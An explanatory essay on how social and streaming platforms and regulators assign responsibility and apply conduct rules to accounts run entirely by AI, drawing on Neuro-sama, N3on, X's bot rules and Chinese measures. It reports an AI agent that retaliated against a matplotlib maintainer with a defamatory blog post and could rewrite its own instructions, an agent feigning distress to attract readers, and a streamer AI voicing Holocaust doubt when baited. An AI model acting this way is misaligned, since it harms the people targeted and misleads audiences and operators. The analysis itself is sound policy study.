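# How Platforms Should Apply Conduct Rules to Accounts Run Entirely by AI

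## What an AI-operated account is and how platforms enforce their rules

Social media and streaming platforms set rules for what users may post or say, and they penalise accounts that break them. A platform can give an account a strike, which is a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties and usually expires. It can also suspend the account, which removes some or all of its functions for a time, or ban it permanently. Platforms designed this system for people, but on some accounts software now writes the posts or talks on the stream, and the public gets the result before anyone has checked it. This software is built on a large language model, an AI system that produces text in response to text. Such accounts exist on X (formerly Twitter), YouTube and Twitch, a live-streaming site that Amazon owns.

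An AI-operated account is one where an AI system produces and publishes posts or speech without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or company that sets it up, configures it and can switch it off.

### Degrees of automation

Many automated accounts fall outside that definition. A shop owner who writes seven posts on Sunday and has software publish one each morning has automated only the timing. Another might ask a chatbot for drafts, read them, and publish the ones she likes. A person still decides on every post, so if one breaks a rule, the platform can treat it like any other post. The definition applies once posts go out without a person's approval, whether the operator is watching and ready to cut the account off or away for the weekend.

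In practice the boundary is blurry. Someone who clicks "approve" on two hundred drafts an hour is hardly reading them, and a platform would struggle to tell that account from one with no approver. Monitoring a live stream is also weaker than approving drafts, because the person can intervene only after viewers have heard what was said.

AI streamers usually work under that weaker kind of supervision. Most of them are VTubers, performers who appear on screen as animated characters. A human actor normally supplies a VTuber's voice and movements, but in an AI VTuber, a language model and a synthetic voice replace the actor. The best-known example is Neuro-sama, which talks with viewers in its Twitch chat. According to VICE's *This Virtual Twitch Streamer is Controlled Entirely By AI*, written in the channel's first months, the streams were fully automated, but the creator, a programmer known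 as Vedal, had a team monitoring both the AI and the chat. "There currently needs to be a human there to moderate," he said.

Posting agents can run with less supervision than that. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on websites or services by itself. In *Humans Are for Ideas, AI Is for Execution*, Moore (2026) described giving one a new X account. Olivia Moore looks for consumer AI companies for the venture capital firm a16z, so she has a professional interest in such products. She set the agent up on the platform OpenClaw, connected it to Anthropic's model Claude and told it to grow the account as fast as possible, with "No constraints, full autonomy". The agent worked out a posting rhythm, replied to other users and made charts, images and video. For a theme, it chose an AI struggling with its place in the human world. The posts got 120 views and no likes.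 Moore saw them in her own feed and was worried enough to ask the agent about them. It replied that the distress was a performance meant to hook readers.

Moore still had considerable influence over the account. She chose the goal and the model. When the results disappointed her, she sent the agent increasingly aggressive prompts drafted by other AIs, one of which described a compelling identity as "essential to your survival". The agent's better ideas included asking her to buy a premium account and to move it to a more capable version of Claude. The account grew only while she promoted it from her own profile. "Full autonomy" here meant that the agent decided the wording and timing of posts, while Moore controlled the money, the choice of model and whether to keep the agent running. This example covers one agent over about a week, and other operators may exert more or less control.

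Automated video channels are the third main kind. A typical one might use software to pick a topic, write a script, generate a voice and pictures, and upload the finished video every day. *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot* (Hu and Freeman, 2026) mentions similar accounts, AI-powered "influencers" that post generated texts and videos and engage with followers. An AI streamer's audience hears each sentence perhaps a second after it is generated, but the operator of a video channel can check a finished video before anyone watches it. The channel counts as AI-operated only if the operator doesn't make that check.

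### Who can affect what is said

A human streamer usually runs the account they speak on. On an AI-operated account, four parties have some influence over what the AI says, and the operator has the most. In the streaming program described in Ready Tensor's *AI VTuber System*, the operator chooses between Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, writes the instructions for the role, sets how random the replies should be, describes what is happening on the stream, and decides which viewers the AI answers or ignores. None of this requires much skill. For example, Open-LLM-VTuber, an open-source program for building AI characters, lets users swap parts by editing a configuration file and change the personality by rewriting a prompt.

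The model provider is the company whose AI model generates the account's words. It chose the training data and trained the model to refuse some requests. It often has no other connection with the account, as with Anthropic and Moore's agent. However, an operator who builds a model at home is also its provider.

The audience also matters far more here than it would for a newspaper column or a recorded video. *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 fans of Neuro-sama, interviewed 12 and analysed logs of the live chat. It concluded that fans pay for highlighted messages largely for the chance to shape what happens on the stream, more than to reward a performance. *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?* (Wei, He and Tyson, 2025) analysed 108,000 Reddit posts and comments and 136,000 YouTube comments, and concluded that viewers and the AI build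 the character together and that it can end up far from its original settings. Both studies drew on people who like the channel, and a fan survey may miss viewers who want to provoke an offensive reply. Neither study measured what share of the AI's sentences viewers had prompted.

However, viewers know who runs the account. Wei and colleagues found that they had the same kinds of worries, such as about health and personal relationships, about the developer that fans of ordinary VTubers have about the hidden actor.

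The platform is the fourth party. Its rules influence what a sensible operator will configure, and it also intervenes directly. *Twitch's approach to brand safety, monetization, and brand suitability controls*, published by Amazon Ads, describes machine-learning systems that continuously scan live video and chat and block unsafe behaviour. If those systems block a viewer's message, the AI may never receive it.

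### Inside an AI streamer

The basic design is a chain of programs. *Open Source AI VTuber Landscape*, a 2026 survey of the open-source software, gives the usual order: speech recognition, a language model, a text-to-speech voice, control of the avatar's face and movements, and a loop that keeps the system running. When a viewer types a question, the software combines it with a persona prompt, a standing description of the character and how it should talk, and usually with some of the recent conversation. The language model then writes a reply. A filter, if the operator has installed one, checks the reply for banned words or topics. The text-to-speech program reads it aloud while the avatar's mouth moves. If a human guest is on the stream, speech recognition turns the guest's words into text, which enters the chain at the same point as the chat.

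A bad sentence can have several causes. A viewer may bait the AI with a question about a massacre, or the persona prompt may ask for an edgy character who insults people. The model can also produce a slur or a conspiracy theory when nobody has asked for one, partly because it learned from huge amounts of internet text and picks its words with some randomness. The operator can screen chat messages before the model receives them, the model's training may lead it to decline, and the filter can block the reply while it is still text. Once the AI starts speaking, only the platform or a person with a mute button can stop it, and viewers may already have heard part of the sentence.

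Filtering is harder because the AI has to answer quickly. Every extra check lengthens the pause before it answers, and the 2026 software survey lists delay across the chain as a main engineering problem. Word filters can also miss sentences that are offensive only in context. Hu and Freeman analysed 1,891 comments from a Neuro-sama fan channel. About 14% raised problems with moderating the AI, and some viewers believed that it got around its filters or that Vedal himself did not understand why a filter had failed. These viewers had not seen the system's code, but their impressions fit Vedal's own remark that filters alone were not enough.

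### The ordinary enforcement sequence

On Twitch and YouTube, enforcement starts when someone reports something an AI-operated account has posted or said, or when an automatic system detects it. If the platform decides that it broke the rules, it sanctions the account and sends a notice. The operator may then be able to appeal, and the account may return. X has additional rules for automated accounts.

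Platforms detect violations by looking at the content, so it makes little difference who or what produced it. Any logged-in user can flag a YouTube video, and human reviewers at YouTube check flags around the clock. Twitch reported that in 2025 it responded to 85% of user reports in under ten minutes and to 96% within an hour. Most reports do not appear to lead to a penalty. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Twitch's hate speech moderation report* (2026) lists 470,558 hate-speech notices and 45,368 enforcements for 2025, or roughly one enforcement for every ten notices. Many viewers can report the same moment, so this ratio does not mean that nine in ten reports were wrong.

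A reviewer then has to decide whether the content broke a rule, which can depend on the speaker's intent. In 2024 Twitch listed "the intent and context" among the factors it considered. Twitch's *Community Guidelines* are stricter on hateful conduct and prohibit a list of examples "regardless of your intent". The list includes Holocaust denial, so a reviewer can apply that ban to a synthetic voice without asking what the speaker meant. But the same policy allows some slurs as terms of endearment when that intent is clear, and Twitch also considers whether the reported user belongs to the group in question. A language model belongs to no ethnic group or religion, and it is not obvious whose intent or identity a reviewer should consider instead.

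Sanctions usually escalate. YouTube typically issues a warning for a first violation. The next violation brings a strike and a week without uploading or streaming. A second strike within 90 days brings a two-week suspension of those privileges, and a third in the same 90 days can lead to the channel's permanent removal. YouTube can also remove a channel immediately for a single case of severe abuse. Amazon Ads compares Twitch's system to penalty points on a driving licence, with serious violations counting for more and staying on the record longer. PC Gamer's *Twitch is changing its suspension policy* reports that minor violations expire after 90 days and hateful conduct after one to two years, and that breaking the same rule again before the earlier violation expires brings a longer suspension. The worst offences immediately bring what Twitch calls an indefinite suspension, which is in effect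 a ban.

In February 2026, Twitch also narrowed its temporary suspensions, which had previously locked users out of their whole account. Tubefilter's *Twitch hopes a nuanced approach can make suspensions less frustrating for streamers* (2026) explains that someone who breaks a rule on stream now cannot go live but can still watch and chat on other channels, while someone who breaks a rule in chat can still go live. One complaint about the old system was that people who stream for many hours have more chances to break a rule. The same concern applies to AI streamers, which can stay on air longer than any person.

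Platforms rely on users learning from enforcement, and this is easiest to see in their notices and warnings. YouTube emails the account holder to say what it removed, which policy the content violated and what to do next, and it counts the penalty period from the date of acknowledgement. It issues warnings because "mistakes happen and you don't necessarily mean to violate our policies". A user who takes a short training course on the policy can have the warning expire after 90 days. Twitch has tried giving suspended users articles to read and quizzes to pass. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the hypothesis that people who understand why a rule exists are less likely to break it again. Twitch gave a similar reason for letting violations expire. PC Gamer quotes the company as saying that the old system ignored users "who had learned from their past mistakes".

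There is some evidence that this works on people. In 2019, YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent* reported that 94% of users with a first strike never got a second, which the company credited to its notices. But some of those users may have stopped posting or opened another account, and others may have broken a rule by chance and would not have done it again anyway, so the figure probably overstates how much users learned.

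At least on Twitch, the appeals process also presupposes a person. An appeal can succeed by showing that the platform made an error, which anyone with the recording could do. But Twitch's *Policies, Guidelines, and Terms* also advise that successful appeals usually include "remorse, taking responsibility". Returning after a penalty requires less. YouTube automatically restores a channel's functions when the penalty period ends, without checking whether anything has changed, though the strike remains until its 90 days are up. Twitch lets users removed for accumulating violations apply for reinstatement after six months.

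When an AI-operated account breaks a rule, the email about the violation goes to an inbox, but what the account says next changes only if someone, most likely the operator, alters the prompt, the filter or the model. An agent with access to that inbox could perhaps read the notice, pass the quiz and write a remorseful appeal, and still produce the same sentence the next evening. A platform can carry out every step of the sequence against such an account, but it is unclear what each step does when no person behind the words understood the rule, meant to break it or can learn from the penalty.

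## Who answers for what the account says

Platforms usually hold the account holder responsible for an account's posts, whether a person or a program wrote them. Under X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, users are "ultimately responsible" for their own actions on an account and for those of connected applications. X tells users to investigate an application thoroughly and understand what it will do before connecting it. That is reasonable for a program that posts the weather, but the rule makes no exception for language models, even though nobody can list in advance what one will say to thousands of strangers. If automated activity breaks the rules, X may hide the account's posts from search results or suspend the account. X can also cut off the developer who wrote the application, which matters when an operator rents a ready-made bot.

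TikTok's wording is at least as broad. A 2024 version of its terms made users "solely responsible (to us and to others)" for activity under their accounts. Since September 2025, TikTok has also had a rule for live broadcasts. BusinessGhana's *TikTok’s new guidelines add subtle changes* explains that hosts answer for anything that happens in their session, even when third-party software translates speech or reads out viewers' comments. TikTok advises hosts to monitor these tools, and Storyboard18's *TikTok tweaks guidelines with new rules for LIVE creators* adds that TikTok holds the host responsible if a tool produces harmful content. TikTok probably wrote the rule with human hosts in mind, but it fits an AI streamer well, since everything the streamer says comes out of such a tool. TikTok has gone further for shopping broadcasts. Social Media Today quotes a rule against "non-real-time verbal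 interaction such as AI-generated voices", so a seller there may not use an AI voice at all.

Twitch and YouTube reach much the same result by attaching strikes and suspensions to the channel. Each platform is enforcing a contract with the account holder, so it doesn't have to show that this person meant to break a rule or even knew about the post. The contract determines who loses the account, but not whether that person is to blame or who is liable to a third party the AI has defamed. The account holder may not be the operator, since a company can own a channel that an agency runs for it.

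### The responsibility gap

The best-known objection to blaming the operator comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets that condition. If a lift fails because of a design fault, the manufacturer is responsible, and if it fails because the owner ignored the manual, the owner is. But a machine that learns from its surroundings can end up following rules that its manufacturer never wrote and its operator cannot inspect. Neither has the required control, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

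An operator could set up a cheerful AI character, go to bed, and wake to find that it has praised a massacre. The operator did not write, want or expect the statement. The model provider finished training the model months earlier and does not know the channel exists. The AI has no reputation or savings to lose, and few people think it can deserve blame. Matthias described machines that keep learning while in use. Most language models stop learning once training ends, but their replies are still unpredictable. Agents that can rewrite their own instructions are closer to what he described.

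One reply is that an operator can be responsible for a sentence without having predicted it, just as a dog owner can be responsible for a bite without knowing whom the dog would bite. The operator could predict that a model talking to strangers for hours would sometimes say something hateful or false. Vedal, who operates Neuro-sama, had people monitoring it, so at least one operator understood the risk.

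Another reply is that the operator had control earlier. Someone decided to put the AI in front of the public, wrote the persona prompt, chose a filter or did without one, and decided whether anyone would watch. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about an incident between OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The US Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general were investigating the incident. Nguyen and colleagues objected to the term "rogue agent" because it draws attention to the model's behaviour and away from the design environment and management's decisions. They warned that investigators who accept the term "risk building the company's defense for it". Their target was a large AI company that controlled nearly everything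 about its agents. A hobbyist who rents a model controls much less, but still chooses the prompt, the filter and the hours.

Another argument for holding the operator responsible is fairness, since the operator collects the donations and advertising income. This argument works well for a profitable channel but badly for a bot someone runs for fun. It also applies to the platform and the model provider, which earn money from the same account.

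Strict liability avoids most of this dispute because it makes a person responsible for a result even if they neither intended it nor were careless. Many legal systems apply it to people who keep dangerous animals. The economist Steven Shavell gave an important argument for it in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If people pay only when they are careless, someone who takes reasonable precautions pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so has no reason to do the risky thing less often. Strict liability gives them a reason by making them pay for those accidents too. That incentive matters for an AI streamer because it can stay on air all day.

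The obvious objection to strict liability is that a careful operator gets the same strike as a reckless one. A platform could partly address this by counting every violation but giving shorter suspensions to operators who had working safeguards. Strict liability also does not answer Matthias's question about blame. The person who must pay or fix the problem may have done nothing wrong, which leaves what some philosophers call a retribution gap.

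### When viewers provoke the violation

Someone other than the operator seems most clearly at fault when viewers bait the AI. Mein-MMO's *Viewers extract terrible statements from AI streamer on Twitch* describes how people tried controversial questions on Neuro-sama in its first weeks. One asked whether the Holocaust had happened. It answered "not sure if I believe it", and a clip got more than half a million views on Twitter. When Twitch suspended the channel in January 2023, Mein-MMO asked whether the AI or the viewers who had provoked it should answer for such remarks, leaving out the operator, whom Twitch had penalised.

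If baiting were a complete defence, operators could profit from it. Ye and colleagues found that Neuro-sama's fans pay largely for the chance to shape what happens on stream, so part of what the channel sells is the same influence that lets a viewer cause a violation. An operator could even supply the bait from a second account. But if baiting were never a defence, hostile viewers could get a channel taken off the air whenever they found a prompt that made it break a rule. Human streamers face a smaller version of this risk when software reads donors' messages aloud, but they can at least decline to answer.

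When a viewer provokes an AI account into breaking a rule, the operator's responsibility seems to depend mostly on how hard the viewer had to work. An operator who opens a chat to the public should expect a blunt question about the Holocaust. X recommends that accounts sending automated replies filter for sensitive language in users' names and posts, which assumes that some users will try to provoke them. A viewer who spends hours building a prompt to defeat a decent filter is closer to a saboteur, so the platform has good reason to go easier on the operator. It can also penalise the viewer if the viewer's messages break a rule, but often they won't, since asking whether something happened is usually allowed.

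The streamer N3on tried to shift the legal risk of his AI stream onto his audience before anything had gone wrong. According to *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself* (Ocho, 2026), he announced on X on 7 September 2026 that he had done his "last stream as a human being" and that the new stream on Kick would never end. He said he was going to bed and asked viewers, "don't make me do anything that can jail me". He wrote that the stream ran on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra and on Higgsfield, an AI video service. He also called himself the first AI streamer in the world, but X users attached a correction pointing out that AI streamers such as Neuro-sama had existed for years.

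The announcement brought a backlash, and some people called him a sellout. N3on responded on a stream the same day, saying, "First off, it's not AI." The rest of his answer fits poorly with that denial. He said that someone had presented him with the opportunity, that he was still streaming every day himself, and that viewers now had something to watch when he wasn't. He also said, "I think they're working on fixing a few of the things". In November, Grayson (2026), in *Man Sentenced To Almost Four Years In Prison For Using AI*, still described the project as an experiment with an AI version of N3on. Neither Ocho nor Grayson mentions a penalty from Kick.

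N3on's joke about jail weakens any claim that he could not have foreseen trouble. He expected viewers to push the AI towards something illegal, but still left it running while he slept. The denial would not have helped him much either, because he had either put an AI on his channel or spoken the words himself. It is harder to say who "they" were. If another company built and ran the overnight stream, it may have had more control over the AI's words than N3on did, but his channel would still have been Kick's most obvious target for a penalty.

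Grayson's article is mainly about a simpler case. A Florida man received 47 months in prison for a fraud that took about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. He posed as N3on, partly by using an AI-generated recording of N3on's voice. This case has no responsibility gap, because the man decided on the lie and used AI to make it convincing.

On the day N3on made his announcement, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that address baiting. Beijing Review's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that anyone who deliberately induces an AI system to generate content that infringes someone's rights and causes harm can be liable. AI service providers can be liable too if someone notifies them of such content and they don't act in time. The guidelines concern harm to identifiable people, though, so they may not cover a viewer who baits an AI into making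 a general remark about a religion.

### When the fault lies in the model

An operator can test a character for weeks before the provider updates or retires the underlying model without warning. A new version may respond differently to the same persona prompt, for example by insulting viewers when the old one would have declined to. This is the operator's best case for being blameless, because the operator has changed nothing and the audience has done nothing unusual.

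X's rules still leave it to the developer to notice when an application stops working well. The developer should make sure that it works well and "confirm that remains the case over time". An operator can test the model every day with the same difficult questions, use a fixed version if the provider offers one, or run an open model on their own computer, where nobody else can alter it. None of these is certain to catch the first bad sentence, so only strict liability can justify a strike for it. Keeping the same model running after receiving the platform's notice is ordinary carelessness.

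A platform's strike against an account doesn't penalise the AI's provider, but people whom an AI has defamed can sue. In the most important recent ruling, a Munich regional court issued a preliminary injunction against Google on 28 May 2026, PPC Land reports. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google relied on German case law that protects search engines when they merely list what others have written. DW explains that the court found this protection did not apply because the AI evaluates its sources and puts the results in its own words. The judges also rejected the defence that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Google Liable for Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), Google's argument that users were responsible for AI-generated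 content failed too.

This kind of injunction does not require showing that Google was careless, so the ruling is close to strict liability. However, it only orders Google to stop repeating the claims. The ruling is preliminary, and Reuters reported in June that Google would appeal.

A court in the US state of Georgia had taken a very different view in May 2025. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won, partly because the journalist, given the company's warnings and his own doubts, had not taken the answer as fact, and partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. The two courts applied different laws to different products, but they disagreed about whether warning users that AI makes mistakes should protect the company behind it. The operator of an AI streamer with "may say anything"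 on its profile would probably have a stronger defence in Georgia than in Munich.

The Munich ruling is hard to apply to a typical AI-operated account because Google both built the model and published what it wrote. X is in the same position with its own chatbot, Grok, but most operators are not. PC Gamer quotes a translation in which the court held Google responsible because "it alone has influence over the AI's offering". That reasoning suggests that the model provider is responsible, although nobody has sole influence over an AI streamer. An expert named Buchner, quoted in an article on longform.social, thought Google's liability rested less on running the AI than on publishing its output. On that reading, the natural defendant is the operator, who publishes the AI's words. Buchner's interpretation fits AI-operated accounts better, but no court appears to have tested it on one.

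### When nobody can find the operator

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he wrote that projects like his were receiving a surge of poor code written with AI. Matplotlib therefore required every new contribution to have a human behind it who could show that they understood the change. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted code on GitHub, the site where the project's volunteers work. According to Willison (2026), the code responded to a request for a minor speed improvement that was labelled as suitable for newcomers. The account belonged to an agent named MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, the platform Moore had used for her X account. Shambaugh closed the submission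 as a matter of routine.

The agent looked through Scott Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the internet for personal information about him and published a blog post called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear that AI would make him unnecessary, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the affair, including "Fight back". Shambaugh worried less about his own feelings than about an employer's AI one day finding the post and treating it as true.

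At first nobody knew whom to hold responsible. Shambaugh wrote that, in theory, "whoever deployed any given agent is responsible for its actions". GitHub's terms likewise require a human to set up any automated account, supply a valid email address and accept responsibility for it. But OpenClaw is free software that people run on their own computers, so no AI company could simply switch the agent off. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reported that the agent was still active on GitHub and that no one had claimed it.

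The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and apologised, as The Decoder later reported. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which reprints a later part of Shambaugh's account, includes their statement. The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. They had given it its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing. They said they had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up. They did not explain why they kept the agent running for six days afterwards.

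The operator's description of the daily routine is more damaging than their apology suggests. When the agent told them that someone had commented on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". When it reported that people were angry about the post, they answered, "you should act more professional". The operator repeatedly had the chance to step in and declined, so they hardly lacked control in Matthias's sense.

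The agent's personality file makes the case a little harder. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, to "Champion Free Speech", and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how mild the file was, with none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator said they did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. If the agent wrote them, the operator had left it running without noticing that its instructions were changing. That comes close to the learning machine Matthias had in mind, although the operator had allowed the editing and could have reread the file at any time.

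Nobody has confirmed the operator's story. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted on its own, he cited 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched them. But the operator was anonymous, waited six days and could have made up the personality file. The estimates are Shambaugh's alone, and he was the target, but they hardly affect who should answer for the post, because in the most likely case the operator was careless and in the other two a person attacked him on purpose.

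The case mainly shows that operator responsibility means little when no one knows who the operator is. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account went inactive. GitHub could have suspended the account at any time without knowing who was behind it. But neither a shutdown nor a suspension gives Shambaugh anyone to sue, and an anonymous operator can start again under another account.

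### China's named operators

Chinese regulators deal with this problem in advance by requiring platforms to verify and register their users' real identities, as Li (2026) notes. The *直播电商监督管理办法* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025), a set of measures on selling goods through live streams, took effect on 1 February 2026. Zhang (2026), in *China Stiffens Oversight of USD644 Billion Livestream E-Commerce Sector*, reports that the new rules cover virtual hosts for the first time. X has a milder rule that automated accounts must name an operator.

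The measures define a livestream marketer, who promotes the goods on air, as a natural person. A virtual host can't be one, so the obvious party to hold responsible is the person or organisation that opens the broadcast. Anyone who actually runs a broadcast room for someone else has the same duties as its operator. *《直播电商监督管理办法》解析系列（中）* (李, 倪 and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agency running a brand's channel can therefore no longer avoid those duties by calling itself a mere service provider. A similar rule for Kick would have covered any company running N3on's stream while he slept. According to Marketing-Interactive, the proposed rules also say that operators must label AI-generated hosts clearly and keep reminding viewers that the hosts are AI-generated.

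These measures apply only to selling, so they don't cover a virtual character that just chats with viewers. Other rules cover some of these cases. Meta-Guide describes national rules from January 2023 that require real-name verification for users of services that generate faces and voices. In May 2023 Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, told users to register virtual humans with the platform and verify their own identities. It also required a real person to control a virtual human's live interaction, which would exclude an AI streamer like Neuro-sama.

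On 3 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration published a broader proposal, draft measures on "digital virtual humans" that cover characters controlled by people as well as those controlled by software. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) explains that the draft distinguishes between companies that provide virtual-human services, suppliers of the underlying technology, and users who publish with it. The service provider would have to sign agreements with the other two assigning responsibility for content security. Such an agreement could settle in advance who pays when a supplier changes its model without notice.

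If a service provider discovers illegal activity, it must respond with measures such as checking identities, issuing warnings, restricting functions or ending the service. When the risk is serious, it must also deregister the virtual human, which penalises the character as well as the person behind it. Fines go up to 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) in cases that endanger life and health. CTILS criticises the draft for giving all three groups broadly similar duties, and suggests that different duties might be reasonable for technology suppliers that never deal with the public. According to Digital Policy Alert, the consultation closed on 6 May 2026 and the draft is still under review.

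## Admission, labels and human checks: the rules of X

A platform has to decide whether to allow AI-operated accounts and how they must identify themselves before it can judge whether one broke a conduct rule. X, then called Twitter, was making rules about this years before language models could run an account. Its written rules still allow AI-operated accounts in 2026. However, its head of product has warned that accounts without a human operating them risk suspension, and X now asks suspicious accounts to show that a person is present.

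### From useful bots to labelled bots

Twitter's *Automation rules and best practices* (2016) started from the view that most automation was "detrimental to the user experience". Twitter made exceptions for bots it found useful, such as an airline account that answered requests with fares and a feed of school closures. These programs copied facts into a template, so their operators knew roughly what they would post. A bot could not post about trending topics or reply to strangers just because their posts contained a certain word. People had to ask to hear from it first, and the operator had to give them an easy way to opt out. X has kept these limits, so an operator whose AI contacts strangers unprompted is breaking the rules.

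In February 2018, Twitter's *Automation and the use of multiple accounts* barred developers from posting identical or "substantially similar" content to several accounts at once, and from using groups of accounts to like, retweet or follow in unison. Developers had until 23 March to comply. The rule on similar content was easier to enforce when bots copied text. A language model can express one opinion in five hundred ways, and a reviewer then has to judge whether the posts mean the same thing.

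Twitter's early rules covered what bots did. In March 2020, it also asked developers to say in a bot's bio or profile that it was a bot, what it was for and who was behind it. In 2021, Twitter introduced a visible label with a robot icon, the word "automated" and a link to the account of the person who had made the bot. Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* (2021) describes a trial of the label in which ten developers volunteered to label 532 bots. About 500 of these belonged to one developer, Andrei Taraschuk, whose bots post works of art, so the trial covered a narrow and unusually harmless group.

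Twitter's lead researcher on the project, Oliver Stewart, said people trusted content more when they knew more about who was sharing it, starting with whether it was a person. He expected labels to make people trust good bots more, but he called the research preliminary. The developers liked the label because it would show people they were dealing with a bot. Hannah Kolbeck ran a bot that reminds people to describe their images for blind users, and some of them had asked it whether it had a life. She also saw a risk that a label naming a bot's creator could expose them to harassment, and gave the example of an anonymous bot that reports every change to a New York Times headline.

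Twitter opened the label to all automated accounts in February 2022. The Next Web's *You’ll now be able to identify Twitter bot accounts by a label* (2022) noted that its use was largely up to developers and that Twitter had not explained how it would verify labelled accounts. Neowin's *Adding a label to a Twitter bot will automatically exempt it* added that Twitter would not audit labelled accounts, and that the owner of a bad bot could choose not to declare it. X's *About automated account labels* now states that the automation rules require labels, but the operator still has to switch the label on. A label is therefore decent evidence that an account is automated, but readers can't safely assume that a person is writing the posts on an unlabelled account.

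In April 2025, X merged its rules on deception into one policy, *Authenticity* (2025), "without removing or changing any current policy language", according to X's *California Terms of Service Report*. The policy prohibits automated accounts that break the developer rules. It also prohibits "manufactured identities" that deceive people, including those with AI-generated profile photos. One person may run up to ten accounts for different purposes. The policy defines an authentic account as one that is honest about its source and identity, so a labelled bot can qualify.

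### What X changed in 2026

In February 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned that accounts with no human tapping the screen risked suspension. Taken literally, his warning covers accounts that post automated earthquake alerts as well as AI personalities. But X's written rules continued to allow automated posts.

X also restricted automated replies. Developers connect their programs to X through its API, an official channel for reading and publishing posts without using the website or app. Since 23 February, according to the technology reporter Cubbins, a program on one of X's ordinary plans can reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. Bier described this as closing "the front door", the first step in "Operation Kill the bots". The change did not affect standalone automated posts.

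This kind of rule is unusually effective because X doesn't have to detect the reply, judge it or penalise anyone. But enterprise customers and public utility apps are exempt, so permission partly depends on what a company pays. The limit also applies only to the API, so it doesn't stop a program that operates X's website the way a person would.

X's automation rules, updated in April, address the second gap by stating that X can permanently suspend anyone who scripts the website. The rules allow automated posts for "entertainment, informational, or novelty purposes", which would cover most AI characters. They also allow AI-written replies, which X says improve engagement, but anyone running an AI reply bot must first get X's explicit written approval. Even with approval, the older limits apply: the other user must have invited contact, the bot may send only one reply per interaction, and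 it must stop when asked.

In July, X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts. According to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026), Bier said that X's core value was "providing an authentic pulse on humanity" and that using AI to engage with users without a human in the loop went against its mission. For Bier, an authentic account has to be a person, whereas the 2025 policy requires it to be honest about what it is. Because he was talking about AI that engages with users, his reasoning applies more clearly to reply bots than to accounts that only post to their own followers. Many who replied to him were pleased, but one suspected that millions of such accounts remained.

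A month later, X launched an official kind of bot. *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how a café could create an account that customers message with their orders. Every such bot automatically carries a label reading "Automated by" followed by the owner's handle, whereas the operator of an older bot could forget to switch the label on.

The technical design also makes the new bots easy to control. According to X, they have no password or login and can be operated only with a token, a secret code that X issues to the developer. Issuing a new token cancels the old one, and the developer can also cancel a token without replacing it, which stops the bot but keeps the account. By default, each project gets one bot. The token lets a bot read posts and send and receive private messages, but X offers no permission to publish public posts. X has therefore built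 its most accountable form of automation for customer service, and developers who want an AI character to reach a public audience must still use the older arrangements.

X made its latest change in October. When an account's activity suggests a bot, X now asks whoever runs it to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint locks, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). X plans to add an option to wave a hand at the camera. The company describes the trigger as "unusual or automated-looking activity" (quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026).

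### A weather poet under these rules

Suppose a woman in Cork sets up an account that uses a language model to write a four-line poem about the local forecast every morning. She doesn't read the poems before they go out. The account has the automated label, names her in its bio and links to her personal account, as X requires in its guidelines for developers. She has also described the project to X in writing. Under X's *Developer Policy*, she must keep to that description, so she would need new approval to use the account for something else, such as political commentary.

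Most of what the account might do has a fairly clear answer in X's rules.

| What the account does | How X's rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Publishes a new poem each morning through the API | Allowed as entertainment, with some doubt about prior approval |
| Replies to someone who mentions it | Needs X's written approval; one reply per interaction |
| Replies to strangers who complain about the rain | Prohibited |
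| Likes other people's posts | Prohibited |
| Posts about a storm while the storm is trending | Prohibited |
| Publishes the same poem by operating the website | Prohibited, with a risk of permanent suspension |

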